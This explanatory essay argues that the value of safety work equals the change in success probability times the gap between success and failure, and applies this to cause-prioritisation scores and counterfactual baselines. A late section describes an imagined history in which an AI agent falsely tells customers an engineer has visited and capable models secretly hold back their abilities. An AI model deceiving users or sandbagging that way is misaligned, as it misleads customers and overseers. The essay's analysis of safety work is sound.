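# Separating the value of advanced AI from the value added by AI safety work

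## What does it mean to separate AI's value from the value of safety work?

The claim that AI going well would be worth an enormous amount is easy to confuse with the claim that AI safety work is worth an enormous amount. The first is about how good the future could be once AI systems match or exceed people at most intellectual work, while the second is about how much difference a fairly small group of people makes by trying to steer that future. Someone might expect AI to cure most diseases and still doubt that safety researchers make much difference, perhaps because AI would turn out fine without them or because their research doesn't help.

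The value of advanced AI is separate from the value that safety work adds because most AI development would go ahead even if no one worked on safety. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave this as a reason for talking more about AI's risks than its benefits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He wrote that powerful market forces drive the technology and that many of its benefits seem inevitable unless the risks derail everything, while people's choices can greatly change how likely the risks are. Amodei has an interest in calling AI inevitable, and governments could in principle slow or stop it. But the distinction depends only on the weaker claim that safety work isn't the reason companies build AI.

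### The terms

Safety work is technical research, policy and other efforts to make advanced AI go well. Capabilities work is the research, engineering and investment that make AI systems able to do more. The economist Li Gan (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, which models a single AI company. The company initially puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. The division is less clear in real companies, and Gan accepts that legitimate safety research can also advance capability.

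Some safety work also pays for itself. Fortune (2026) pointed out that many of the steps Anthropic has taken against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and controllable, which most businesses want anyway. A company with no interest in preventing catastrophe would still take some of these steps for the money. The question is the value of "dedicated" safety work, which people do for the sake of safety and not because it pays.

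The counterfactual value of an action or a group is the value of the world with it minus the value of a baseline world without it. For AI as a whole, the baseline is a world that never develops advanced AI. For safety work, it is a world where companies still build advanced AI and do whatever safety work is profitable, but nobody does the rest. Much of the confusion between the two opening claims comes from using AI's baseline to value safety work.

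Baselines can also go wrong in less obvious ways. In Gan's model, capability research eventually finishes, and the computing power it used becomes available to customers. If a modeller instead assumed that customers get less computing power after the research finishes than while it is still proceeding slowly, slowing down for safety would appear to benefit customers. The modeller would then credit safety research with a gain that really comes from that assumption. Gan avoids this by assuming that, in every scenario, customers get all the computing power they can use once capability research finishes.

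An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives the examples of humanity losing control of its future to AI systems and a dangerous group using AI to gain lasting power over everyone else. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the term for a near-total loss of value this century. *Supplement* (MacAskill, 2026) counts a loss as near-total if the outcome is within 0.1 percentage points of zero, on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best future humanity could feasibly reach is 100 percent.

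People who want to do good often choose between causes by scale, tractability and neglectedness, as in *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, a chapter of the career guide by the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Scale is how much better the world would be if people fully solved the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the share of the problem that a given proportional increase in effort, such as a doubling, would solve. Neglectedness is how little effort already goes into the problem. It matters because one extra person is a much larger proportional increase in a tiny field than in a huge one. Multiplying the three gives the good that one more person or dollar does. The result depends heavily on how the problem is defined, and "the risk from AI" has a much smaller scale than "everything AI could bring".

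### The arithmetic

A small example makes the distinction concrete. Its numbers are illustrative, and none of them is an estimate. Let a future in which advanced AI goes well be worth 100, a world without advanced AI 10, and an existential catastrophe 0. Let the chance of a good outcome be 90 percent without dedicated safety work and 93 percent with it. (What the true default chance is, and on what evidence, is a separate matter.)

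| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value with AI, no dedicated safety work | 0.90 × 100 + 0.10 × 0 | 90 |
| Expected value with AI and dedicated safety work | 0.93 × 100 + 0.07 × 0 | 93 |
| Whole upside: AI going well, compared with no AI | 100 − 10 | 90 |
| What AI adds by default | 90 − 10 | 80 |
| What the unsolved risk is worth | 100 − 90 | 10 |
| What safety work adds | 93 − 90 | 3 |

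(That 90 turns up both as an expected value and as the whole upside is a coincidence of the numbers.)

Without dedicated safety work, AI's expected value is 80 out of a possible 90. The missing 10 is the expected loss from catastrophe. Safety work reduces that loss by 3, leaving 7. Crediting safety work with the whole upside of 90 therefore overstates its value thirtyfold, and crediting it with the full 10 overstates its value more than threefold.

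The calculation works for any numbers. Write S for the value of success, F for the value of failure, p₀ for the chance of success without safety work and p₁ for the chance with it. Without safety work the future has an expected value of p₀S + (1 − p₀)F. With safety work it is p₁S + (1 − p₁)F. Subtract one from the other and the terms collapse:

Value added by safety work = (p₁ − p₀) × (S − F)

The value added by safety work is the change in the probability of success multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure. Here that is 0.03 × 100 = 3.

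This formula doesn't include the value of a world without AI. Suppose that world were worth 60 instead of 10, because medicine and science would do well enough without AI. The whole upside would drop from 90 to 40, and what AI adds by default would drop from 80 to 30, but safety work would still add 3. If the world without AI were worth 95, building AI would be a mistake, since its expected value is only 90. Safety work would still add 3 by reducing the expected loss. So someone who thinks building AI is a mistake can value safety work as highly as an enthusiast does, provided they agree on how much better success is than failure and how much the work changes the odds.

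### Why the upside multiplies

AI's benefits still matter to safety work, because a better future means more to lose in a catastrophe. If success were worth 200 instead of 100 and catastrophe were still worth 0, each percentage point of probability would be worth 2 instead of 1, and the same three points would be worth 6. The value of each point is proportional to the difference in value between success and catastrophe.

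It is a mistake to add the upside of advanced AI to the value of safety work. If a safety programme achieves nothing and leaves the chance of success at 90 percent, multiplying the change in that chance by the value of the future gives the programme a value of zero, however good the future is. Adding the upside would instead credit it with 90 in the original example and 190 in the richer one. A glorious future is therefore not evidence that a piece of safety work is valuable unless there is also some reason to think the work changes the odds.

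In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky correctly separated the value of AI from the value of safety work when explaining why the grantmaker Open Philanthropy would prioritize the subject. He expected the consequences of AI progress to be mostly positive, but he chose the cause because he could think of nothing else as likely to be so transformative on a similar time frame with such a large gap between the best and worst outcomes. That gap is S − F. The rest of his case, about whether useful work was possible and whether others were already doing it, concerned the change in probability.

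### Filling in the two factors

The change in probability is the harder factor to estimate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea that the odds are fixed and says that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that getting the risk that low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a year of safety research without a slowdown reduces the risk by fewer percentage points than Amodei's essay would suggest. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, says that nobody knows how productive safety research is.

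One can assume how productive safety work is and calculate its value from that. In one of Gan's scenarios, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. On the scale of the example, those cuts would be worth 24 and 11, far more than 3. But they depend on risk judgements that Gan feeds into the model and does not present as estimates. The scenario also starts with a company that already spends 5 percent of its computing power on safety, so the results measure the value of extra safety work and not the value of the first 5 percent.

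The stakes, S, may be lower than the average value of a surviving future, because S depends on how good the future would be in the particular worlds that safety work rescues, and those may be worse than average. MacAskill illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. A well-run world has a 2 percent risk of catastrophe and, if it survives, reaches 19 percent of the best feasible value. A badly run world has a 38 percent risk and reaches only 1 percent. On average, a surviving future looks worth about 10 percent. But if someone has just averted a catastrophe, there is a 95 percent chance that they live in the badly run world, and the future they saved is worth 1.9 percent on average. Reducing risk by one percentage point is then worth about a fifth of what the 10 percent average suggests. The worlds that need saving could instead be the better ones. If a given amount of computing power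 can yield far more capability than people now expect, both the danger and the possible value would be higher. MacAskill finds this argument less persuasive but calls the matter debatable.

F need not be zero either. MacAskill notes that on many views a future under misaligned AI would still contain something of value. If that future were worth 5 in the example, safety work would add 2.85 instead of 3, a small difference compared with the uncertainty about the odds.

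Safety work can also improve a future in which humanity would have survived anyway, for example by keeping power from concentrating in a few hands. MacAskill thinks there is more to gain from this than from making survival more likely. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and would then reach 10 percent of the best feasible value. Removing all risk to survival would add 20 percent times 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80 percent times the remaining 90 percent, or 72 percent. But he is much less sure that anyone knows how to do it. In the formula, this kind of work adds a second term, the chance of success times the improvement in S. If safety work in the example also raised the value of success from 100 to 102, it would add another 0.93 × 2, or 1.86. Safety work is still credited only with the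 improvement, not with the original 100.

### Who needs the distinction

Donors need this separation because they fund additions to existing work. The 3 in the example is the value added by all dedicated safety work together. A donor deciding on the next grant needs its marginal value, meaning what one more unit of effort adds given what everyone else already does. That can be far below the average when a field is growing fast. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest whose figures are often best guesses, estimates that AI safety funding from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) will grow from about $400 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion in 2026.

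People choosing careers face the same problem. In 2022 Benjamin Hilton, writing for 80,000 Hours, estimated that around 300 people worked directly on reducing the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe. By February 2026 Qureshi put the number focused on the most important challenges from AI, a somewhat broader group, at a few thousand. AI going well was just as valuable as it had been four years earlier, but the contribution of one more person may well have shrunk, or grown if the new arrivals lacked experienced people to guide them. We can't tell which happened from the size of the upside.

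When a government slows AI to reduce risk, it can lose some of AI's benefits. Gan's hypothetical regulator lowers risk by making customers give up some services, so the more useful AI is, the more they lose from a slowdown. A government can also value safety without counting any of AI's benefits. MacAskill starts from the roughly $10 million at which US agencies value a statistical life. At that rate, cutting the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone in the country by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 per person, or more than $1 trillion in total. To value a particular programme, we again need to consider the probability that it would achieve that reduction.

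AI companies have the strongest temptation to blur the distinction between AI's value and the value of safety work, because many of them claim to provide both. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, says it was built to address both AI's potential and its challenges, and has committed a combined $25 billion to curing diseases and "AI resilience". It expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year in those two areas plus jobs and community programmes. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts the foundation's AI safety giving for 2026 at about $250 million. Money for cures may do a great deal of good, but it should be counted separately from money that lowers the risk from AI.

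The value of AI and the value of safety work are harder to separate in Anthropic's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. On risk, he later writes that the company hoped to lower overall risk "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist". Judged against the same baseline, an industry without Anthropic, the company can claim only the cures that other companies' models would have missed or reached later. Its effect on risk is also mixed. Amodei says that leading the field helps Anthropic pull its rivals towards safer practices, but also speeds the whole field up. He believes the record favours this strategy. Nobody can observe the AI industry without Anthropic, so even whether the company has raised or lowered the chance of a good outcome is a matter of judgement.

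## How does counting AI's whole upside distort the scale of AI risk as a cause?

Anyone who scores AI as a cause can define the problem narrowly, as the risk of catastrophe, or broadly, as "making AI go well", which includes every cure and invention that AI might bring. Either definition can work, but the estimate goes wrong if someone takes the size of the problem from the broad definition and the amount of existing effort from the small field that works on the risk.

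### Three ratios

People can rarely estimate directly how much good one extra person or dollar does, so 80,000 Hours splits it into three parts that they can at least guess at:

Good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of the problem solved) × (share of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

Scale is the good done per share of the problem solved, tractability is the share solved per percentage increase in resources, and neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources per extra dollar. When the three are multiplied, the shared terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra dollar. An earlier version of the framework assessed tractability qualitatively. 80,000 Hours then gave it a numerical definition that lets the terms cancel, but they do so only if "the problem" means the same thing in scale and tractability,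 and "resources" means the same thing in tractability and neglectedness.

Causes can differ by factors of thousands, so 80,000 Hours scores each part on a logarithmic scale, where two points stand for a factor of ten and people can add scores instead of multiplying the parts. For neglectedness, a problem scores 0 if it attracts $100 billion a year, 2 if it attracts $10 billion, and 4 if it attracts $1 billion. For tractability, it scores 8 if doubling the effort would solve all of it, 6 if that would solve a tenth, and 4 if a hundredth. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that the problem with the higher total is the better choice when the gap is four points or more, and treats a gap of three or less as a close call.

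80,000 Hours advises defining a problem carefully before scoring it. Narrow problems tend to score higher than broad ones. For example, fighting malaria looks more pressing than global health because malaria is an unusually promising part of global health. A motivated person could therefore raise or lower a problem's score by defining it more narrowly or broadly. 80,000 Hours also says to assess scale and neglectedness together for the same problem, because their ratio is what matters in the end.

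When 80,000 Hours measures neglectedness, it counts only the resources that people intend for the problem, because counting accidental help proved impractical. For example, biomedical researchers in general probably do more to slow ageing than the few who study it directly, but their work doesn't count as effort on ageing. The tractability estimate corrects for this, because doubling the direct effort solves a smaller share of a problem when other people already do much of the useful work. The same applies to the safety work that AI companies do for commercial reasons. The more risk that work removes, the less we can expect a doubling of dedicated safety work to achieve.

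### What the upside does to the score

In the earlier example, AI going well is worth 100, a world without AI 10 and a catastrophe 0, and the chance of success is 90 percent before anyone does dedicated safety work. Removing the risk entirely would be worth 10, while the whole upside is 90. Using the whole upside as the scale makes the problem look nine times as large, which adds 1.9 points to its score. The published scoring table stops at 16, the score for a problem whose solution would cut the risk of extinction by 10 percent, about the size of the risk in the example. The whole upside would score almost 18.

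Two points wouldn't settle much by 80,000 Hours' own standard. A mistake about neglectedness can be far larger, because companies spend much more on AI than anyone spends on making it safe. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, put the capital spending of five technology companies at up to $828 billion for 2026. Amazon accounts for $220 billion, Alphabet for up to $205 billion, Microsoft for about $170 billion, Meta for up to $145 billion and SpaceX, which now includes the AI company xAI, for up to $88 billion. The total is only a rough proxy for spending on AI, because it includes some spending on other things and leaves out salaries and every other company.

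The estimates of AI safety funding in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $0.57 billion for 2025. Some of that money is counted twice because it passes through two funders, and the total excludes what AI companies spend on safety in-house. More than half is expected to come from a single grantmaker. According to Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the organisation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

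On these figures, spending on AI is about 450 times spending on safety. A problem that receives $1.85 billion a year scores about 3.5 for neglectedness, while one that receives $830 billion scores about −1.8, which is below the bottom of the published table. So someone who scores "making AI go well" but counts only safety spending gives it 5.3 points more for neglectedness than if they had counted all AI spending.

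How much this affects the final answer depends on tractability. Suppose, purely for illustration, that another $1.85 billion of safety spending would raise the chance of success from 93 to 94 percent. The extra money then adds 1, and any correct use of the formula should give that answer. The table applies the formula in five ways, treating gains as proportional to spending.

| What the scorer counts | Scale | Share solved by 1% more resources | Existing resources | Value of an extra $1.85 billion |
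|---|---|---|---|---|
| The risk throughout | 10 | 0.1% | $1.85 billion | 1 |
| Whole upside for scale, the risk for everything else | 90 | 0.1% | $1.85 billion | 9 |
| Whole upside for scale and tractability, safety spending as resources | 90 | 0.011% | $1.85 billion | 1 |
| Whole upside, with all AI and safety spending as resources | 90 | 5% | $830 billion | 1 |
| Whole upside, with all spending for tractability but only safety spending for neglectedness | 90 | 5% | $1.85 billion | about 450 |

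A gain of 1 solves a tenth of the risk but only a ninetieth of the whole upside. If the scorer lowers tractability to match, the larger scale doesn't change the product. Including all spending on AI doesn't change it either. The extra $1.85 billion then increases spending by only 0.22 percent but still solves 1.1 percent of the problem, so each 1 percent of extra resources solves about 5 percent. That rate is high because all of the extra money goes to safety, and it couldn't last for long. If the extra money were spent as AI money usually is, nearly all of it would buy data centres and chips, and the calculation would measure the value of more AI.

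The wrong answers come from mixing definitions. Combining the scale of the upside with the tractability of the risk gives 9. Calculating tractability against all AI spending, but counting only safety spending as existing effort, gives about 450, which is absurd when the best future in the example is worth 100. Logarithmic scores make this error easy to miss because it adds only 5.3 points to the total.

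People seldom work out tractability this carefully. 80,000 Hours considers it the hardest of the three factors to score, and in 2022 Hilton called AI risk "moderately tractable" while stressing how much assessments vary. That phrase could describe the risk or the whole upside, so it won't correct a scale that is too large. Scoring the risk is simpler because the figures for safety spending and most of the evidence about tractability already refer to it.

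### What published cases count

In his 2016 case for making AI a priority, Karnofsky listed many benefits, from faster medical diagnosis to fewer traffic accidents. But he rated the cause's importance as extremely high because of the risks, mainly people misusing AI and accidents with systems that pursue the wrong goals. He likewise acknowledged that AI research was a large and growing field with significant corporate funding, but called the cause neglected because most of that research was not about reducing the risks.

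Karnofsky's point about the large gap between the best and worst outcomes is easier to misuse. In the example, that gap is 100 and the unsolved risk is 10, so someone who used the gap as the scale would add exactly two points to the scale score. The scale is the gap multiplied by the chance of the bad outcome. Karnofsky's rough impression was that a catastrophic accident was not very likely overall, partly because he expected people to take precautions. He also allowed for the chance that AI would not transform the world soon. He thought it was at least 10 percent likely to do so within 20 years, and judged that the stakes more than made up for the long odds.

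Hilton's 2022 profile for 80,000 Hours most clearly separates the value of advanced AI from the value of safety work. Under scale, Hilton says that AI could do a huge amount of good but quantifies only the harm, a roughly 10 percent risk that AI causes an existential catastrophe within 100 years. Under neglectedness, he counts about $50 million spent in 2020 on reducing the worst risks and mentions the billions spent on capabilities only for contrast. The uncertainty in the risk estimate affects the scale score more than counting the whole upside would. Hilton notes that some experts put the risk as low as 0.5 percent and others much higher than 50 percent, which is at least a hundredfold range, or four points.

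Out-of-date spending figures can also distort the score more than counting the whole upside does. Safety funding for 2026 is about 37 times Hilton's figure of $50 million for 2020, so using the old figure overstates neglectedness by about three points. Growth between 2025 and 2026 alone lowered the neglectedness score by about one point.

Qureshi's 2026 article for 80,000 Hours separates the benefits and risks less sharply. Qureshi describes the cause as addressing the risks and, more broadly, making the future of AI go well, and says too few people work on it "given the scale of the changes we may be about to see". The argument treats rapid change mainly as a source of danger, because it leaves institutions less time to adapt. Qureshi also accepts that the risks are probably lower if AI changes the world less, or more slowly. The scale of the changes is therefore evidence about the size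 of the risk, not a reason to count the whole value of the transformation as a benefit of safety work.

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, from 80,000 Hours' career guide, also lists cheaper clean energy and new medical treatments among the things AI could bring, but its three top problems are loss of control of advanced AI, AI-enabled concentration of power, and engineered pandemics. The guide measures the first of these by lives saved. Reducing a risk that could kill everyone by one percentage point would save about 80 million people in expectation, even without counting future generations. The guide uses an upper estimate of about $1 billion a year for existing work on alignment and control, which aims to make AI systems act as intended and to limit the damage if they don't.

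80,000 Hours also describes most of the AI entries on its current problem list as dangers. One exception is AI tools that could help humanity make better decisions at critical moments. Even for these tools, the right measure of scale is the improvement that work on them would bring, not the value of everything people might later do with AI.

These texts don't count the whole upside, but a reader who combines them could make a similar mistake. The guide estimates that about 1,000 people research alignment and control, and that only tens work directly on preventing AI-enabled concentration of power. Qureshi counts a few thousand people working on the most important challenges from AI, and the problem list gives fewer than 10,000 for AI risks worldwide. The numbers differ partly because some cover more of the problem than others. Going from 10,000 people to 1,000 adds two points for neglectedness,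 about as much as the whole upside adds to scale. So someone who takes the scale of all AI risks together, but counts only alignment and control researchers, can overrate the cause just as badly without counting any benefits. This matters more now that 80,000 Hours covers more kinds of AI risk. According to its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025), it added a profile on AI-enabled power grabs near the top of the list and began writing up several newer challenges.

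### If catastrophe is the default

Counting the whole upside distorts the scale more when catastrophe is less likely without dedicated safety work. 80,000 Hours reports that some people, often employees of AI companies, expect developers to deal with the dangers in the normal course of building AI. If that made the default chance of success 99 percent, the unsolved risk would be worth only 1, and using the whole upside of 90 would add 3.9 points to the scale score. At a 50 percent chance of success it would add only half a point, and if catastrophe were nearly certain, the distortion would disappear.

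Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a view of this last kind in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). 80,000 Hours describes their position as being that controlling advanced AI is basically impossible with the current approach, and that the only answer is to stop building generally capable AI. If they are right about the danger, nobody gets the cures or the prosperity unless someone first finds a way to make AI safe, so it is fair to say that almost all of AI's benefits depend on safety.

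In the revised example, the chance of success is 5 percent without safety work and 90 percent with it, and the other values are unchanged.

| Quantity | Default chance of success 90% | Default chance of success 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with safety work | 93% | 90% |
| Expected value of AI without safety work | 90 | 5 |
| Expected value of AI with safety work | 93 | 90 |
| What the unsolved risk is worth | 10 | 95 |
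| Whole upside | 90 | 90 |
| What safety work adds if companies build AI regardless | 3 | 85 |
| What safety work adds if society can decline to build AI | 3 | 80 |

In the pessimistic version, safety work adds 85, nearly as much as the whole upside. The unsolved risk is worth 95, so counting the whole upside would slightly understate the scale. This is because a catastrophe would destroy the 10 that the world is worth without AI and everything AI could have added.

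The figure of 85 depends on companies building AI whatever the odds. If society could decline to build it, the sensible choice without safety work would be to keep the world without AI, worth 10, rather than accept an expected value of 5. Safety work would then add 80. A complete solution would add 90, the whole upside, because it would let people safely build AI that they would otherwise not have built. So someone who expects catastrophe by default, and also expects society to hold back until AI is safe, is right to use the whole upside as the scale.

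The option of not building AI matters only if the default chance of success is below 10 percent, because AI's expected value is then lower than the value of a world without it. At 90 percent, the option makes no difference, because AI is worth building even without dedicated safety work.

It also means that the value of safety work can depend on how good a world without AI would be, though not when companies will build AI regardless. If that world is worth 10, declining to build AI adds 5 in the pessimistic version and safety work adds another 80. If medicine and science would do well enough without AI to make that world worth 60, declining adds 55 and safety work only another 30. Two people could therefore agree that AI is almost certain to end in catastrophe and still disagree about whether stopping it or making it safe would add more value.

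Society probably doesn't have the option of stopping. Companies and governments that are racing one another would have to agree to it, and the companies are already spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If there were an even chance that society would stop, the baseline would be 7.5 and safety work would add 82.5. In this example, safety work adds between 80 and 85 whatever the chance of stopping, but that chance would matter much more if the world without AI were worth 60.

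The assumption that safety work raises the chance of success from 5 to 90 percent matters far more. The scale of the problem doesn't support that assumption, and Yudkowsky and Soares would reject it for research within the current approach. If research raised the chance only from 5 to 6 percent, it would add 1, which is less than the 3 it adds in the original example, even though the problem is nine and a half times as large. If society would still decline to build AI at a 6 percent chance of success, the research would add nothing.

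Failed research could still be useful as a warning. 80,000 Hours argues that if the problem is unsolvable, more research would help people find that out sooner and give them better grounds for pausing AI development. In the pessimistic version, a warning that persuaded society not to build AI would be worth 5, or 55 if the world without AI were worth 60.

A problem can be enormous and neglected and still be a poor choice if extra effort does little to solve it. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as an example. It accounts for almost two thirds of ill health worldwide and few institutions study its causes directly, but many scientists think it would be very hard to prevent. Karnofsky had long thought AI risk important and neglected, but his biggest reservation was that work done so early might be futile. He changed his mind because he came to think transformative AI could arrive within 20 years, and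 because conversations about open technical problems convinced him there was already useful work to do.

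## What would happen without dedicated safety work?

Safety work adds value only by changing the odds of a good outcome, so valuing it means guessing what those odds would have been without it. Nobody can observe that world, and people picture it differently. Some imagine that nobody works on safety at all. Others imagine that companies do the profitable safety work and nobody does the rest, or that today's field continues without one project.

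### Three baselines

In the running example, dedicated safety work raises the chance of success from 90 to 93 percent, and each percentage point is worth 1. But suppose the 90 percent estimate was for a world with no safety work of any kind, and companies would have achieved two of those three points anyway because safer products sell better. The chance of success without dedicated work is then 92 percent, so dedicated work adds only one point.

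| World without the work | Chance of success there | What the comparison with 93% measures | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody works on safety | 90% | All safety work, profitable or not | 3 |
| Companies do only the safety work that pays | 92% | All dedicated safety work | 1 |
| The present field continues without one more project | 92.99% | That project | 0.01 |

The relevant figure is 0.01 for a donor considering a grant to the project in the last row, and 1 for someone asking whether the whole dedicated field is worth its cost. Hardly anyone needs the 3, because a company that made no effort to get its models to follow instructions would have little to sell.

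The companies' two points have to include safety work they would have done if nobody else had. Suppose profitable safety work accounts for half a point today and dedicated work for two and a half. If companies would have done one and a half points of that dedicated work themselves once customers complained, dedicated work still adds only one point.

A world without safety work also differs from a world that never had a safety movement. *What just happened?* argues that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing AI's capabilities over the past decade. People still dispute whether reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers, improved safety. *The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines a history without DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in which nobody took the risks seriously. In this scenario, investment starts years later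 and companies treat language models as dull office software. By the time they discover that bigger models work much better, they have faster chips and almost no safety norms, so the final stage of development is quicker and more dangerous.

The essay acknowledges that a story isn't evidence, but the story shows that a world without the movement might not have had more time to solve the problem. Anyone judging the movement's whole record has to imagine a history like this. A donor in 2026 doesn't have to, because the companies already exist.

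### Work that others would have done later

Without dedicated safety researchers, others would probably do much of the same research eventually. Doing it sooner helps only if it would otherwise be finished too late. Suppose a safety method adds one percentage point to the chance of success if it is ready before dangerous AI arrives. Dedicated researchers finish it in 2027, and companies would otherwise have finished it in 2030. The dedicated researchers make a difference only if dangerous AI arrives between those dates, because before 2027 the method would not be ready, and after 2030 it would be ready without them. If the chance of dangerous AI arriving in that period is 20 percent, their work adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success.

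A short head start matters more the sooner people expect dangerous AI. In Patel's (2026) interview *Paul Christiano*, the head of the Alignment Research Center put the chance of superintelligence within a year at maybe one in three if nobody slows down. By superintelligence he means AI that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling. On that view, a finished safety method held back for a year would have about a one in three chance of coming too late.

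Forecasts used to be longer. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, from August 2019, Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, gave a 50 percent chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two decades, though he was very uncertain. If each of those 20 years was equally likely, a one-year head start had a 2.5 percent chance of mattering. The two forecasts concern different levels of AI, but the difference in urgency is still large. However, short forecasts make slow research less valuable, because a method that needs ten years of work won't be ready in three.

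Safety work can also come too early. The economist Robin Hanson argued this in the same series of interviews, which Shah summarised in his Alignment Newsletter. Hanson expected AGI to take centuries. He thought that perhaps a hundred people should pay attention to the problem, and that most further effort would be wasted until there was a concrete design to study. Researchers now have plenty of concrete designs, so this reason for waiting has mostly gone.

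### Shah's 90 percent

The interviewers also asked Shah how likely it was that things would go well by default, without additional intervention by safety researchers. He said 80 to 90 percent, then settled on 90, though he worried that this was far too confident.

His main reason was that he expected AI to improve gradually. Systems would then fail in less serious ways before any failure caused extinction, and he thought researchers would fix the underlying problem instead of patching the symptom and redeploying. His example was fairness, which attracted a lot of research once people noticed that AI systems were unfair. He also expected developers to be careful, because extinction would be as bad for them as for everyone else.

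He gave two more reasons, which he considered sketchier. More powerful systems would probably be easier to understand, because they would learn concepts that people also use, such as wanting and deceiving. And in the classic arguments for catastrophe, AI is a general intelligence attached to a separate, badly chosen objective, but real systems didn't seem to him to work that way. If AI instead jumped from below human level to far above it within a week, he put the chance of doom at 70 percent, perhaps more, though he trusted that number even less than the others.

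None of the three published wordings of the 90 percent estimate matches the question. AI Impacts' summary gives it as the chance that AI will not cause human extinction "by adversarially optimizing against humans", even without additional intervention from current longtermists (people who give priority to the long-term future). *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* gives it as the chance that AI systems will be safe without additional intervention. Shah's newsletter gives it as the chance that, without additional intervention by longtermists, AI would not cause an existential risk.

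Readers objected that the narrow and broad versions could both be 90 percent only if almost all the danger came from AI acting against humans. The narrow version leaves out people deliberately using AI to cause a catastrophe, for instance. Shah replied that the narrow version was the best one, and a note in the transcript limits the whole interview to AI systems pursuing goals that are not our own. He also advised people not to take the number too seriously, since on another day he might have said 80 or 95, but probably not 70 or 99.

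The wordings also differ about which work is missing. Shah's reasons depend on ordinary AI researchers noticing problems and solving them, so his estimate fits a world where companies and academics work on safety and longtermists don't. Even then, "additional" may leave in place everything longtermists had done by 2019. And Shah gave no second figure for the chance of success with their help, so nobody can calculate the value of safety work from his estimate alone. (The 90 percent in the running example doesn't come from him.)

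According to the newsletter, Christiano said in a 2019 interview that he thought AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by roughly 10 percent, and that a concerted effort by longtermists could cut the loss to 5 percent. If a future without that risk is worth 100, the effort could add 5.

### What they think now

Shah now leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Speaking for himself in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025, he still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely. According to a summary by his interviewer, Robert Wiblin, he also still expected people to see the problems coming. Shah saw some remaining risk when AI systems first become powerful enough to take over. He and Wiblin also discussed why success in aligning today's models isn't strong evidence about superhuman ones.

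Christiano sounds far more worried than he did in 2019. He opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that Christiano called it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as rapidly as possible. Christiano told Patel that the risk over the next year was more like 10 percent than 1 percent.

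Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September. He wrote at the time that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level (Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). He now wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft. He speaks as a private citizen and admits that few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

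Neither man was describing a world without dedicated safety work. Christiano's estimate of about 50 percent is for the world as it is, with thousands of people working on safety. If he is right, the risk without them is presumably at least as high, unless they do more harm than good. But we can't tell from his forecast whether safety research has cut the risk from, say, 60 percent to 50 or done nothing.

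Low risk wouldn't show how much safety work had helped either. The evaluation group METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited.

### Companies, universities and governments

In the imagined history without a safety movement, a telecom company rewards an AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited. The company apologises after an outcry, but businesses respond to such incidents mainly by buying dashboards and tools that produce plausible explanations after the fact. Later, a few developers fund research on giving AI better objectives because misbehaving systems cost them money. This part of the story is easy to believe, since companies have good reason to fix faults that customers notice.

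Companies have much less incentive to fix a fault that stays hidden until an AI system is powerful enough to do irreversible harm. No customer will have complained about it, and the company may not get another chance to fix it. In the same story, the most capable models secretly hold back their abilities, and the companies keep deploying them because they are profitable.

Companies' current safety work is a poor guide to what they would do without the safety field, because people from that field run some of their safety teams. Wiblin describes Shah as one of the more influential people to come out of the field, and Christiano led alignment at OpenAI. If such people persuaded their employers to do more safety work than was profitable, counting all company safety work as commercially motivated would give dedicated work too little credit.

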